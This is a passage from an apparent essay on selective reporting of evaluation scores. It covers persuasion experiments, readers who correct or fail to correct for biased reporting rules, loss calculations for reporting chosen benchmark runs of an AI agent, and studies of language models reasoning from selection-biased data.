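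A sender who wants the receiver to accept the project should show the bin he knows about if it is red, and otherwise show the other bin, whose color he doesn't know. Senders did this 84% of the time. If they always do it, a blue bin means that both bins are blue and the project is worthless. After a red bin, the project's expected value is 67 points, whereas it would be 75 if the sender had picked a bin at random. A receiver who ignores the selection therefore wrongly accepts the project after seeing red when the sure payment is 70, and after seeing blue when it is 10.

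Eighteen receivers faced human senders, and another eighteen faced a program that always followed the strategy. All of them first played 30 rounds in which the sender had no private information.

| Case | Should accept | Accepted, human sender | Accepted, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, payment of 70, sender uninformed | 100% | 51% | 65% |
| Red, payment of 70, sender informed | 0% | 46% | 46% |
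| Blue, payment of 10, sender uninformed | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| Blue, payment of 10, sender informed | 0% | 43% | 37% |

The change in behavior was statistically significant only with the program. This fits the idea that people correct more when they can rely on the sender's strategy. However, acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups once the sender was informed, and eighteen people per group is a small sample. Even with the program, nearly half of the receivers' decisions in the red case were wrong. Receivers lost 3 points on average from that mistake, compared with 10 from accepting after blue. They may have thought harder about the case where more was at stake.

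Degan and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments on commitment. In one by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017), senders chose a disclosure strategy in advance and could revise it later with some probability. As the theory predicts, senders benefited from commitment. But when they could not lie about the evidence, stronger commitment made their messages less informative. An evaluation score is also evidence that the sender can't lie about, so holding an evaluator to a rule may not by itself improve the reports. In another experiment, Nguyen (2017) found that people playing a simple persuasion game moved closer to the theoretical prediction as they gained experience.

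### Audiences that contain both kinds of reader

An average correction of 64% could mean that every reader removes 64% of the bias, or that 64% of readers remove all of it and the rest remove none. Farina and colleagues show that a model of the second kind, with a fixed mix of sophisticated and naive receivers, can account for the errors they observed.

The difference matters because squared error punishes large mistakes heavily. If a share s of readers take the score at face value and the others correct it fully, the average loss is

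variance of the reported run + s × β².

The best biased rule has a lower average loss than the middle run's 0.050 only if at least about 72% of readers know the rule and correct for it. For reporting the highest run, the threshold is 80%. If 36% of readers were naive, the average loss would be 0.054, and the middle run would be the better choice. If every reader instead removed 64% of the bias, the loss would be 0.042. When the estimates from Farina and colleagues' experiment are read as shares of sophisticated readers, some are above 72% and some are below.

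Evaluation reports often have mixed audiences. The engineers who commissioned the evaluation may know the rule, while a manager sees the score on a slide and a customer sees it in an advertisement. An evaluator who expects this can use a smaller offset. With u = 1 − 2r as before, the offset that minimizes the average loss satisfies

(1 − s)u⁴ − 2u + 1 + s = 0.

If 30% of readers are naive and runs land within 5 points of the true rate, the best offset falls from 2.28 points to 1.1. The average loss is then 0.048 (on the scale of width 1), compared with 0.051 for the original offset and 0.050 for the middle run. Once half the readers are naive, the best offset is zero. So bias helps a little whenever most readers correct fully, but with 30% naive readers the advantage is already too small to be worth explaining the rule.

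Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, look for a way to protect readers who never correct for bias. In their model, two advocates with opposite aims choose which of their findings to show, and the reader averages what appears. Suppose a fifth of all findings have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate fills half the display with 9s and the other fills half with 4s, the reader concludes 6.5. Cao and Sun instead reserve a space for each finding in advance and leave it empty if the advocate withholds that finding. The advocate for high values can then fill only a fifth of its spaces with 9s, while the other can fill four-fifths with 4s. The reader sees one 9 for every four 4s and concludes 5.

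This works only when each side has many findings, so it would do little for an evaluator with three runs. I infer that a large benchmark could use it by having the agent's maker and a competitor each choose task results from their own preassigned lists.

### When a reader gains without noticing the selection

Some readers do better with a selected result even though they take it at face value. Di Tillio and colleagues show this in the 2018 version of their paper for a reader who must accept or reject. A reader who treats the higher of two draws as a random draw accepts more often, which means more wrong acceptances and fewer wrong rejections. If the reader has no initial leaning and the noise is symmetric, the two effects cancel exactly. If the noise is normal and the reader leans strongly enough toward rejection, the reader gains.

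In the earlier example, the agent's true solve rate is either 22% or 25%, and each run's score has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Suppose the two rates are equally likely. Switching is costly, so the company's gain from switching is the true rate minus 24.5 points, and it wants to switch only if the expected rate is above 24.5%. Without a report, the expected rate is 23.5%, so it would keep its current agent. If it sees one random run, it does best to switch when the score is above 24.7%. It uses the same cutoff in every row of the table because it doesn't know that anyone has selected the run.

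| What the company unknowingly receives | Wrongly switches | Wrongly stays | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random run | 3.6% | 42% | 0.100 |
| The higher of two | 7.0% | 18% | 0.118 |
| The highest of three | 10.3% | 8% | 0.102 |
| The middle of three | 0.4% | 38% | 0.149 |

The company's strict cutoff already prevents most wrong switches, so the higher of two runs mainly helps it recognize a good agent. A company that knew about the selection would raise its cutoff and gain 0.133. With the highest of three runs, the advantage over a random run almost disappears, and the company would gain much only if it were more reluctant to switch. A skeptical reader therefore has less reason to worry about selection, but an evaluator with three runs still has no reason to send the highest, because the middle run again does best.

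Degan and colleagues' receivers also gained from selection, but in different circumstances. When the sure payment was 40, receivers leaned toward acceptance, since the project was worth 50 points on average, and their expected earnings rose from 54.2 to 57.3 points once senders could select. If the sender follows the strategy, a red bin means that the project is worth at least 50 and a blue one means that it is worth nothing, so accepting after red and rejecting after blue is always right, and even a receiver who knows nothing about the selection would do this. When the payment was 70 and receivers leaned toward rejection, selection lowered their expected earnings by about 1.6 points. With normal noise, the reader who leans toward rejection gains instead. So a developer can't tell from its own caution alone whether unnoticed selection will hurt it.

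### AI models as readers

A developer may give evaluation reports to a language model and read only the model's conclusions. Some recent work suggests that models also have trouble with selected data, but it doesn't test whether they can correct a score when they know the reporting rule.

In *CausalGame* (2026), language models choose a design after studying data from a simulated world, and their score is the design's survival rate. In some scenarios, the data are unrepresentative because of how they reach the model. Models that could act as agents scored 63.8% on data with selection bias and 72.5% after balanced sampling removed the bias. Models that worked from prompts alone scored 65.4% and 72.6%. Submitting the initial design unchanged scored 49.0%, so the models still learned something from biased data. But they had to discover the selection, which is harder than applying a correction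 that an evaluator has announced.

An AI reader can also introduce bias through its own choice of evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) examines research agents that search for documents and write cited reports. What an agent finds early on affects what it searches for next, which documents it includes and when it stops. You can't tell from the finished report which of these steps shifted its conclusion. The proposed correction is a statistical calculation based on logs of how likely the agent was to select each document and to continue to each further round. It is applied from outside, so it doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own bias.

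A developer could treat an evaluator's bias in the same way. If the developer knows that the rule's upward bias is 2.28 points, a short script can subtract that amount before any person or model sees the score. The script would apply the full correction every time, but it would still subtract 2.28 if the evaluator had changed the number of runs or the noise had a different shape.
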